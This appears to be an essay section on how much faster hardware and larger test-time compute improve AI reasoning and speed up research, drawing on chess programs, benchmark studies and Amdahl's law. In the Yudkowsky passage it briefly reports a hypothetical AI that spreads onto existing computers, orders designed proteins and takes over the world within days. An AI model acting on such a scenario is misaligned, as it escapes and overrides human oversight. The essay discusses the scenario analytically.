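| 1,000 | 2,925 | 469 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 189 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 137 |

Braun set these ratings by matches against Stockfish 13 with a fixed number of positions per move, so they are not directly comparable with human ratings. By the Elo formula, the program with 1,000 searches would score about 94% against a copy with 100, but with 100,000 searches it would score only about 69% against a copy with 10,000. A tenfold speed advantage over a copy of the same program would therefore be close to decisive when the slower copy has 100 searches, but far from decisive when it has 10,000.

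The true gain from the last increase may be somewhat larger than 137 points. The ratings come from matches of 100 games each, and the estimated gain against a second set of opponents was 179 points. Strong chess programs also draw many games, which compresses their rating differences.

Another reason is that the program ran several searches at once when it had many to do. It ran four at a time at 10,000 searches and sixteen at a time at 100,000, to keep the graphics card busy. In ordinary tree search, each search uses the results of all the earlier ones to choose its path, but when sixteen run together, each has to choose without the results of the other fifteen.

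Braun measured how much running searches in parallel weakens play. With 1,000 searches per move, running sixteen at once made matches about eleven times faster and lowered the program's rating by 45 points, which could be due to chance. With only 100 searches per move, it lowered the rating by about 235 points. Running searches in parallel is therefore almost as good as finishing each step sooner when there are many searches per move, but not when there are few.

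Braun also tested whether a smaller, quicker network could make up for its weaker judgement by searching more. He trained one with about 470,000 weights, about a thirteenth of the full network's 6.3 million, using positions from the full program's practice games. It reached a rating of 2,697 with 10,000 searches and 2,873 with 100,000, which was still 241 points below the full network with 10,000.

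This comparison would be unfair if the small network finished its 100,000 searches in less time than the full-sized network used, as it would if speed rose in proportion to the reduction in size. Braun doesn't give the small network's time per search, but an earlier network of almost the same size ran 186 searches in the time the full-sized one took for 64, so it was about three times as fast. At that rate, 100,000 searches with the small network would take as long as about 34,000 with the full-sized one. The small network would then have had more than three times as much search time and still played worse. This estimate is rough because the two final networks also ran on different software.

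Speed came closer to making up the difference in another of Braun's experiments. When both networks made 25 searches, one with 1.3 million weights was 176 points weaker than the larger one it had learned from. When the smaller network made 58 searches, which Braun estimated took as much computation as the larger one's 25, it was only 38 points weaker. But with 250 searches each, the gap grew to 258 points. More search helped the better network more, so the weaker one would need a growing speed advantage to keep up.

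### What games leave out

Chess and Go have exact rules, so a program can always calculate what position a move will lead to. But weather forecasters start from incomplete measurements of the atmosphere, and small errors in these can grow into large errors in the forecast. Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a drop of about a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of three-day temperature forecasts. That error was 3 degrees in 2017. If the trend continued, halving it would take about 30,000 times as much computing power. Some of the past improvement must also be due to better measurements and methods.

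A game program can also practise without contact with the outside world. AlphaGo Zero could play millions of games in three days because a computer can simulate Go perfectly with very little computation. A chemist can't find out this way whether a new compound is toxic unless somebody has already built an accurate simulator, and thinking faster doesn't shorten an experiment on living cells.

Finally, a finished game gives the program an undisputed result to learn from. Braun's project shows what can happen when that result is missing. An earlier version of his program left the last part of very long games out of its training, to keep their noisy positions from dominating the data, and searched those positions only briefly. It became bad at finishing games it was winning, and up to 32% of its games reached the move limit with no result. The program then recorded its own quick estimate as the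 outcome, and more than a third of the new training positions carried such estimates. They made the network worse at finishing games, so more games reached the limit. Faster hardware alone would have produced this faulty data sooner. The program's play recovered after Braun restored the missing positions and made several other changes.

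## Do language models reason better when they can think for longer?

A faster chess program can find better moves because it can search further. A language model writes one token after another until its answer is complete, so on a faster chip it would normally just finish sooner. Developers can use the time saved in two main ways, by letting the model write a longer chain of reasoning before it answers or by having it attempt the same question many times and picking one of the answers. Both increase test-time compute, the computation a trained model uses to answer.

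### One long chain or many attempts

A longer chain of reasoning lets the model try an approach, detect that it fails and try another. Researchers call this sequential scaling. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) also uses the term internal scaling for models that adjust how long they reason based on the question's difficulty. In parallel scaling, several copies of the model work on the question separately. A program then chooses one answer, for example by taking the most common one or checking each one.

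Ten extra chips can run ten more attempts at once, but the model has to produce each token faster to write a much longer chain of thought by the same deadline.

Suppose each attempt has a probability *p* of success, independently of the others. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
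|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.997% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.996% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will probably solve it at least once if it tries a thousand times. But then somebody has to find the right answer among the 999 wrong ones. If a program picks one at random, the chance of success is still 0.1%. Taking the most common answer works only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts make it more likely that the wrong answer will be chosen.

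Even a fairly good check may not be enough to identify the right answer. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and 1% of wrong ones. From a thousand attempts at the problem with a 0.1% success rate, the check will accept about eleven answers, of which one is right. Ten thousand attempts will produce about 110 accepted answers, with the same share of right ones.

The formula also overestimates how many problems in a set will be solved if some are much harder than others. In *FrontierMath Tier 4*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, describes two runs of OpenAI's model GPT-5 Pro on 48 research-level mathematics problems. Each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight, or 17%. If the model had a one-in-eight chance on every problem, two runs should have solved about eleven. The runs used different software around the model, but the overlap suggests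 that it was good at a few of the problems and had little chance on the rest.

### What larger budgets have bought

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Lite, a set of faults in real software. It fixed 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result by any system at the time was 43%. Brown and colleagues point out that such gains carry over directly to practical work in fields like programming and formal proof, where a computer can check the answers.

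If every fault had been equally hard, 250 attempts with a 15.9% chance each would have fixed practically all of them. Even a fault with a 1% chance per attempt would have had a 92% chance of being fixed. Most of the 44% left unfixed were therefore probably close to impossible for that model.

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* that the best way to use test-time compute depends on how hard the question is. Matching the method to the difficulty was more than four times as efficient as always generating a fixed number of answers and keeping the best. With equal total computation, a small model given more time could beat a model 14 times larger, but only on problems the small model already sometimes solved.

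*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports a more extreme case, in which a model with a billion weights, using a well-chosen search method, beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The search also relied on a second model, which scored steps of the reasoning. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared methods on eight open models and found that none was best in every case, but that for a given type of model, the best achievable result kept rising with the amount of computation.

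Some methods of making models think for longer stopped helping quite early. *s1* (2025) found that the ones it examined eventually levelled off or ran into the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. A program can get around that limit through compaction, which replaces older parts of the text with a summary the model writes.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) used compaction when it gave models up to 50 million tokens for each cybersecurity task. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, on joint work with the company Irregular, reports that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Older models gained less, while models released from November 2025 onward could make use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as such tests usually allow. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose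 from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

If each doubling of tokens adds the same number of percentage points, further gains soon require very large numbers of tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If the trend continued, reaching 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens per task, 48 times as many as reaching 30%. Chess programs similarly gain a roughly fixed number of rating points each time their computing power is multiplied by ten.

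Larger token budgets also let models complete longer tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* uses a stricter version of METR's time horizon that requires a model to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%. For the best models on AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. If a deadline left time for only 2.5 million tokens, running the model 20 times faster could produce the same gain.

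### Where extra tokens run out of use

AISI's researchers also tested models outside cybersecurity. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than usual on five sets of tasks. The models could submit as many as 999 answers in a run. In half of the runs, they learned after each submission whether it was right, or for medical questions how well it had scored. The gains, averaged over all six models and both kinds of run, varied greatly:

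| Tasks | Usual budget in tokens | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
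| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The programming tasks gained little partly because their usual budgets were already large. On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at the limit. But on the medical questions, about 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the knowledge, though the grading or the software around the models could also be responsible. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it rests on only twelve problems.

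On several tests, the models stopped producing new answers long before they had used all their tokens. To prevent unproductive loops, McFadyen and colleagues stopped a run once the model had given three answers in a row with the same meaning. On FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, 92 to 100% of the runs without feedback ended this way. Some models might have found a new idea if the runs had continued. Still, the result resembles Vinge's prediction that a fast mind of fixed capacity would end up like a repeating tape loop.

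Telling the models whether their answers were right kept them searching for longer on some tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting them resubmit answers raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback, but by only 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Outside a test, nobody can usually tell a model whether its answer to an open question is right, so the gains without feedback are a better guide to ordinary use.

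Even the lower figures are generous, because a run counted as successful if any of its answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most of the tests. But in a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some tests.

### Steps that cannot run side by side

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total number of tokens. They counted a task as solved if any of the ten runs solved it, which assumes a perfect way to choose among them. At the full budget, the average success rates were:

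| Tasks | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

Ten short attempts did much better than one long one on the first two tests, whose questions a model can answer without tools. On the other three, a model has to write code, run it and build on what it learns. Ten shorter runs did no better there until each had a budget of at least half a million tokens, and their final advantage was small. The newest models gained least from extra attempts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten shorter runs than with one long run.

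The "serial scaling hypothesis" of Liu and colleagues offers a reason parallel attempts can't always replace a long chain. It holds that progress on many important problems requires more steps in sequence, however much parallel computation is available. In their Sudoku example, several people could fill in different blanks of an easy puzzle at the same time. In a hard puzzle, each blank may depend on others, so extra people would have nothing to do until the earlier blanks were filled. A hundred easy puzzles might take as much total work as one hard one, but only the easy puzzles would go faster with more people.

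Liu and colleagues define this precisely using circuits of simple logic gates that solve a problem with *N* inputs. They call a problem parallel if a circuit can solve it whose width (roughly, the number of gates working at once) grows no faster than some power of *N*, and whose depth (the longest chain of gates) grows no faster than some power of log *N*. Adding a million numbers is parallel, since adding them in pairs takes only about 20 rounds. A problem is inherently serial if no such circuit can solve it. Most computer scientists believe that some problems an ordinary computer can solve in reasonable time are inherently serial, but nobody has proved it.

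One pass through a language model has a fixed number of layers, so on this view it can't solve inherently serial problems once they are large enough. Writing out a chain of reasoning removes this limit because the model makes another pass for each new token, building on the earlier ones. If a model has a hundred layers, writing a thousand tokens takes it through 100,000 layers in sequence. Ten such models that each write a hundred tokens do the same total work, but each goes through only 10,000 layers in sequence.

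The ten models could try to skip ahead by guessing the intermediate results. If each step has ten possible results and a model has to guess ten steps, it will be right about once in 10 billion attempts. The number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of steps skipped, so parallel hardware can replace only a few steps in the chain.

In support of the hypothesis, Liu and colleagues cite experiments on mathematics tests in which longer chains of reasoning beat majority voting with the same number of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues' comparison seems to show the reverse, but they assumed that the best of the ten runs would always be chosen. A majority vote can choose wrongly, so both results could hold for the same model.

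Liu and colleagues acknowledge limits to the hypothesis. A problem can be inherently serial in general even though most cases people meet are not, and a parallel method may give a good enough approximate answer. For some harder problems, the number of possibilities is a greater obstacle than the length of the chain of steps. Running more attempts at once may then help as much as running them faster, if a computer can recognise the answer.

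### Reasoning past the right answer

A longer chain of reasoning can also lead a model to get a question wrong that it would have answered correctly at once. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which this happens. In one, the model is told that it has an apple and an orange, along with irrelevant statements about probability, and is asked how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90% as it reasoned for longer. When the distractions were computer code, accuracy fell to about 80%.

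In their written reasoning, the models often noticed the simple answer and then went back to the distractions. Familiar wording caused a similar mistake. Gema and colleagues described a room with a 50.7% chance that two people share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it instead of answering "one". OpenAI's o3 did better when more distractions made the paradox harder to recognise.

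Longer reasoning also changed how models weighed evidence. Claude Opus 4 had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Study time was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with grades, but the model relied more on sleep and stress when it reasoned for longer. Giving it a few examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in two ways. They asked the models to use more or fewer tokens, and they also had each model answer a question five times with no length requested, then compared its shorter and longer answers. The second method has the same weakness as the study of grandmasters' slow moves, since a model may write more when it is already confused. DeepSeek R1's accuracy on the fruit question with five distractions fell from 70% to 30% between its shortest and longest answers, but showed no such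 fall when the researchers requested more reasoning. Claude Opus 4's accuracy declined with both methods, so longer reasoning probably did cause some of its mistakes.

Results on logic puzzles were similarly mixed. All three main models did worse in their longer answers, which often went through every possibility and cast doubt on sound deductions. When Gema and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to reason for longer, its accuracy rose, then fell, then recovered.

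These tasks were designed to mislead. On standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not lower accuracy, but it is wasteful. Gema and colleagues cite earlier research on overthinking in which reasoning models wrote far more than ordinary ones on simple sums and were hardly more accurate.

The evidence for 2026 models is indirect. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models, two of them from 2026. On medical questions, the models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. On SWE-Bench Pro they kept their correct answers, presumably because they could run the code and see that it worked. This suggests that newer models can still overthink when they can't check their answers. The study didn't include trick questions like the fruit-counting one, so it doesn't show whether newer models would still miscount.

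### Research tasks with 2, 8 and 32 hours

*RE-Bench*, published by METR in November 2024, compared language models with human experts over different lengths of time. The 61 experts attempted seven machine-learning research tasks, such as making a program for graphics chips run faster, in eight-hour sessions. The language models acted as agents that could write and run code on the same machines.

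With two hours each, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored about twice as high as the best agent. METR divided the larger budgets among separate attempts and counted the best result, so the 32-hour scores reflect repeated attempts as well as long thought.

The agents could produce and test solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts. This gave them an early lead, but the experts made better use of the later hours. METR's result supports the view that speed alone is not enough, at least for 2024 models.

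Newer models make much better use of long runs. One of AISI's cybersecurity tests, a simulated attack on a company network, would take a human expert about 20 hours. Models can now finish it, though none has done so with fewer than 30 million tokens. On a test by Epoch AI, a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing programs, making progress that would have taken a human engineer weeks. But no people took these tests under the same time limits, so the results don't show whether today's models would be ahead of people on METR's tasks after 32 hours.

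### Better models or longer thinking?

In AISI's simulated 32-step network attack, too, newer models improved results far more than larger token budgets did. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8, almost six times as many. AISI found that increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by at most 59%.

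Epoch AI ran a harder test in 2026 with open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 conjectures that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, chose as especially difficult and interesting. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. It had one attempt, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

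A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the other four models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, settled none. Epoch AI then gave Astra further attempts, some with larger budgets, and the total rose to five:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
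| No. 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Number 1, from 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked whether the largest number in such a set of *n* numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Astra proved that no such fraction exists.

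All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original run. Counting failures, the first two solutions therefore cost about $10,000 each and the other three about $67,000 each. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the extra attempts, because Epoch AI spent part of the money on solving the same conjectures again. Astra had also already disproved number 1 in the original run, but Epoch AI did not count that solution because it cost $405, which was over the $300 limit. Astra was able to exceed the limit because OpenAI had not yet published its prices, and Epoch AI had used GPT-5.6 Sol's lower prices instead.

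The conjectures that Astra solved in one of three attempts support Adamczewski and Bloom's conclusion that "spending more finds more". But Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures, two to five at each, and solved none. If each attempt had had a 10% chance of success, about 17 would have succeeded. Astra's chance per attempt was therefore probably very small on most of these conjectures, at least with budgets of this size, and repeating the attempts would be an expensive way to solve them.

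The same data suggest that a better model can help more than a larger budget. Astra disproved number 74 every time, at an average cost of $159. Sol failed after spending $300, which bought at least three times as many tokens as Astra needed on average, because Sol's tokens cost about half as much. However, Sol made only one attempt and might have succeeded on another. The older models may also have had useful ideas that they could not write out in Lean. Snell and colleagues' small models beat much larger ones only on problems that the small models could already sometimes solve, and the older models may have been able to solve few of these conjectures.

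Epoch AI's results page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. It is hard to tell whether they required a better model or more thinking, because companies often don't disclose how many attempts they made. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the tokens needed to find Astra's ten earlier solutions would cost roughly $2,000. That would be about $200 per solution, but that figure may leave out attempts on problems that Astra failed to solve.

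Faster chips would not have raised Astra's score in Epoch AI's original run. Its 66 other attempts reached the spending limit before the 72-hour limit, so at the same price per token, faster chips would have made them fail sooner. If the provider charged more for faster service, as is common, the model would have had fewer tokens. The successful attempts, which took between 5 and 84 hours, would have finished sooner. At ten times the speed, the slowest disproof of number 1 would have taken a little over eight hours instead of three and a half days.

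## How much of a project does faster thinking shorten?

An AI system trying to prove a theorem spends most of its time computing, so faster chips shorten the task almost in proportion to their speed. Most projects also involve work that a faster mind can't speed up, such as growing cells, building instruments or waiting for other people. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that the parts of a computation that can't be divided among processors limit the gain from adding more of them. His reasoning, known as Amdahl's law, also applies to a project with a faster thinker.

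Suppose thinking takes up a share *p* of a project's time and becomes *s* times faster. The thinking then takes *p*/*s* of the original time, while the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

A ten-month project might consist of nine months of thinking and one month of waiting for an experiment. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would finish the thinking in about six and a half hours. It would still have to wait a month for the experiment, so the project would take about a tenth as long.

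| Share of the project that is thinking | Whole project at 10 times the thinking speed | At 1,000 times | At 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

When thinking is half the project, a millionfold speed-up is hardly better than a tenfold one.

The law assumes that the fast thinker needs the same experiments as the slow one. A thinker with more time to plan might need fewer, and would gain more than the table shows. The law also assumes that thinking and waiting don't overlap. A biologist who writes up last month's results while this month's cells grow wouldn't finish sooner by writing faster.

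### Discoveries that wait for other discoveries

In the "Returns on Speed" section of his 2013 report, Yudkowsky argues that the main difference between the eleventh century and the twenty-first is time for events to happen one after another. Nobody could have invented the jet aeroplane at the same moment as the internal combustion engine, or the transistor before someone had discovered electricity and told others about it. If people spent much of those centuries working out the next step, a civilisation that thought faster could have made the same progress sooner.

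He finds the same pattern in industry. The chip maker Intel spent about 17% of its sales on research and development, so it could, with difficulty, have doubled its research staff. Yet it did not do this to bring out new chips twice as fast. He infers that Intel expected its best future discoveries to depend on ones it had yet to make. Carl Shulman, who commented on a draft, suggested that Intel might also have been waiting for discoveries made elsewhere.

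Yudkowsky also thinks science gains far more from an extra decade than from extra scientists. The number of scientists grew enormously during the twentieth century, yet he judges that the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He admits he does not know most fields closely.

The implications for machines depend on the cause of this pattern. If discoveries must be made in sequence, extra researchers have little to do, and only faster ones would help. But human institutions may also waste the extra people. For instance, scientists may cling to old theories until they retire, or an organisation may have room for only a few people who feel responsible for important work. Yudkowsky finds this second kind of explanation more plausible. If he is right, many copies of an AI system might work together much better than many scientists do, which weakens the case that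 speed matters more than numbers.

Yudkowsky's example of people combining their abilities badly is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played a team of over 50,000 people on the internet. About 5,000 of them voted on a typical move. The team played far better than its best member could have done alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. Yudkowsky accepts that the game is much weaker evidence because Kasparov had been reading the team's online discussions.

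### Telescopes, and laboratories that close at night

Yudkowsky accepts, for some fields, the common objection that fast thinking is useless without fast instruments. Particle physicists wait for accelerators and many astronomers wait for space telescopes, so astronomers who thought twice as fast would get little more done. Pure mathematics is at the other extreme, because the speed of thought is almost the only limit on its progress.

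He thinks most fields are closer to mathematics in this respect. Astronomers schedule every minute on a large telescope, but most laboratories close at night so that their staff can sleep. This suggests that staff limit the work in most laboratories more than equipment does. Two things weaken this evidence. Some work continues while a laboratory is closed, such as cells dividing in an incubator. A researcher who never slept could also do more manual work, which a faster mind alone could not.

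Instruments that limit the speed of a project now might not always do so. Laboratories have had little reason to buy very fast equipment while slow human brains had to direct it. If thinking became fast and cheap, investors would move their money into improving the equipment, because the return would be better. But building new instruments takes much longer than rewriting a program, so they could still hold back a system that was otherwise improving very quickly.

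Yudkowsky replies that a fast mind might get around the delay by learning more from existing data. If it could work out by thought alone how proteins fold, it could design useful ones, order them from a laboratory and use them to build molecular-scale machines. He therefore compares such a mind to a "high-speed human civilization trapped in a box with slow Internet access" rather than to a single prisoner.

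Part of this scenario has since come true. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins so well that its creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The kind of molecular machinery he described has not followed. AlphaFold is a narrow tool, so this doesn't show what a fast general mind would have done with the predictions. But even AlphaFold's success depended on slow experiments, because it learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured over several decades.

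Yudkowsky concludes that ever-faster chips probably won't be a key continuing factor in an intelligence explosion, contrary to what he believed sixteen years earlier. He expects better algorithms to matter more, and he expects an AI system to spread onto existing computers rather than wait for new chip factories. He still thinks that some very fast thinking will happen at some stage, and that any wait for instruments may look short to people. He jokes about a system that takes over the world in four days and complains of having waited 20,000 subjective years for a delivery of proteins. Such a system would have to think about 1.8 million times faster than a person.

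### A year of thought in a day

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber* takes its fictional room from the Japanese cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z*. Two people can shut themselves in it for a day while a year passes inside, a 365-fold speed-up. They can't leave early, send messages or receive supplies.

Gwern finds few good uses for a chamber in which a year passes for each day outside. A researcher whose laptop breaks inside may have to wait a year for another, and a team that takes a wrong approach has no outsiders to point this out. Companies in a close race might still pay for the head start. Google could send its Android programmers in and receive a year's worth of improvements the next day, but other people would still have to review the changes, test them and send them to customers at the usual speed. Gwern cites Amdahl's law as the general reason the gains are small.

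Few computing jobs would need the room either. A company that wants a year of computation by tomorrow can run 365 servers for a day, unless the calculation involves a long chain of steps that must run in order.

Gwern then lists four ways in which a mind running on a computer would be better off than a person in the room:

- It can communicate. At 365 times normal speed, a web page that loads in one second would seem to take six minutes, which is tiresome but much better than waiting for up to a year. The mind could work on something else in the meantime, or slow itself down.
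- It can rely on the outside world's power stations and factories, so it needn't bring a year's supplies.
- It can obtain new resources and may be able to change itself in ways a person can't.
- It doesn't age. A person could earn a dozen doctorates in the room only by giving up the best years of their life.

He suspects that people who dismiss fast minds are picturing someone locked in the room. The four differences resolve the complaints about isolation, but Amdahl's law still applies. A mind that switches to another task while an experiment runs gets more done in total, but the first project finishes no sooner.

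In one respect, people in the room would be better off than a fast mind, because their experiments would speed up with them. They could observe decades of ageing in monkeys within weeks, or test a clock built to last 10,000 years in about 27 years. A mind outside the room that ran 365 times faster would have to wait decades for the monkeys to age, and the wait would seem 365 times as long.

### Two views of what thinking cannot hurry

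In *Thinkism* (The Technium, 2008), the technology writer Kevin Kelly criticizes the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thought alone. Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading everything published about them, because the necessary data don't exist yet. Experiments on living things take days, months or years, and thinking faster doesn't speed up a cell's metabolism. A computer model of a cell could run quickly, but somebody would have to check it against real cells, which still function at their normal speed. He expects a superhuman AI system to speed up science, but not to produce breakthroughs on the day it appears.

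Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, accepts most of these limits in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He lists five things that restrict what intelligence can achieve: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too complex or chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws, and the laws of physics. He still guesses that AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years.

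Kelly and Amodei disagree mainly about how much it matters who chooses the missing experiments. Kelly treats the experiments as a long list that somebody has to work through. Amodei thinks roughly one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, may account for more than half of progress in biology. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which he takes as a sign of skill rather than luck. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s, but nobody realised for another 25 years that it could be used to edit genes. Better thinking could probably have shortened that delay, though biologists spent some of those years on experiments to find out what CRISPR does.

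Amodei predicts a tenfold acceleration instead of a hundredfold one because some experiments have to follow others. Fitting a century of progress into one year would require too many things to work the first time, including animal studies and expensive new equipment. Clinical trials also take time, though less for drugs that work very well. Regulators approved the first mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and he thinks they could have done it in two.

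Amodei imagines AI systems that work 10 to 100 times faster than people, but that speed alone is unlikely to produce the tenfold speedup he predicts for biology. By Amdahl's law, thinking 10 times faster could speed up biology tenfold only if biologists did nothing but think. Even at 100 times the speed, thinking would have to make up about 91% of the work, which is hard to believe of a field where animal experiments take months. Most of the predicted gain must therefore come from the systems' other advantages. Amodei assumes that they are more intelligent than Nobel Prize winners and that millions of copies run at once. He also thinks that many, perhaps most, of the major discoveries don't depend on one another, so the copies could pursue them at the same time.

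Kelly goes too far in the other direction when he says that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider. They might well find something in existing collider data that others had missed, as the history of CRISPR suggests. But they would eventually run out of data, and thinking faster would only make them run out sooner.

### More code, but not many more releases

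Software development is a test of Amdahl's law because AI has greatly sped up one part of the work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. If coding had become 2.8 times faster and nothing else had changed, coding would have been about 36% of the work behind a release. This estimate is rough because 180% was the highest increase and people may have used the tools to write more code instead of finishing the same code sooner.

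Code review can limit how much time a software project saves when programmers write code faster. Researchers found in July 2026 that programmers were submitting pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, at 2.09 times the earlier rate, and they drew attention to the load on reviewers. If every change needs a human reviewer and the reviewers work no faster, the extra changes will wait in a queue.

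Figures from AI research support the same conclusion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Technical workers in a METR survey thought that AI had made them only 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of about 4. These numbers come from different groups, and people may judge their own productivity badly. Cunningham and colleagues find the size of the gains hard to interpret but the upward trend clear.

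Machines can also take over the human work that limits a project's speed. Gwern points out that as a person's software tools get faster, the person's own work takes up almost all of the remaining time. A company then gains little from even faster tools, but a great deal from automating the person's part too. During the translation of Bun into Rust, copies of Claude reviewed one another's code, which greatly reduced the time spent waiting for people.

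### The company that has only a week

People disagree most about how much speed would help in AI research, because the AI it produces could make further research faster. Thinking is one part of the work. Another is running experiments, which consist largely of training and testing models and take a lot of computing power.

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), approach the question through imaginary companies. One has far less time and fewer researchers than a real AI company, but the same total amount of computing. In one version of the comparison, each company gets 10 million chip-years:

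| Company | Chips | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 500 million | about a week |
| Ordinary | 10 million | a year |
| Automated | 200,000 | 50 years |

The slow company's staff would barely have time to read one set of results before the week was over. The automated company stands for a laboratory whose AI researchers think so fast that one calendar year feels like fifty, and their chips seem correspondingly slow. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that we should expect the automated company to make much more progress than the ordinary one if we think the slow company would make much less, but only a little more if we think the slow company would do nearly as well.

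The two comparisons may not mirror each other exactly. The slow company would struggle partly because today's methods suit today's balance between researchers and chips. The automated company would also have an unfamiliar balance, which would slow it down rather than speed it up. Also, fifty times as many chips can't complete a training run in a fiftieth of the time, because the chips have to keep exchanging data. The slow company might therefore fail for lack of fast hardware as well as lack of time to think.

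Greenblatt doubts that the balance makes much difference. The computing power used in AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, and researchers have kept finding good uses for it. One counterargument is that researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest current models. Those models have grown too, so the number of such experiments a company can run may have changed little.

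The comparison also assumes that the fast researchers use extra time as well as people do, but the agents in METR's RE-Bench tests did not.

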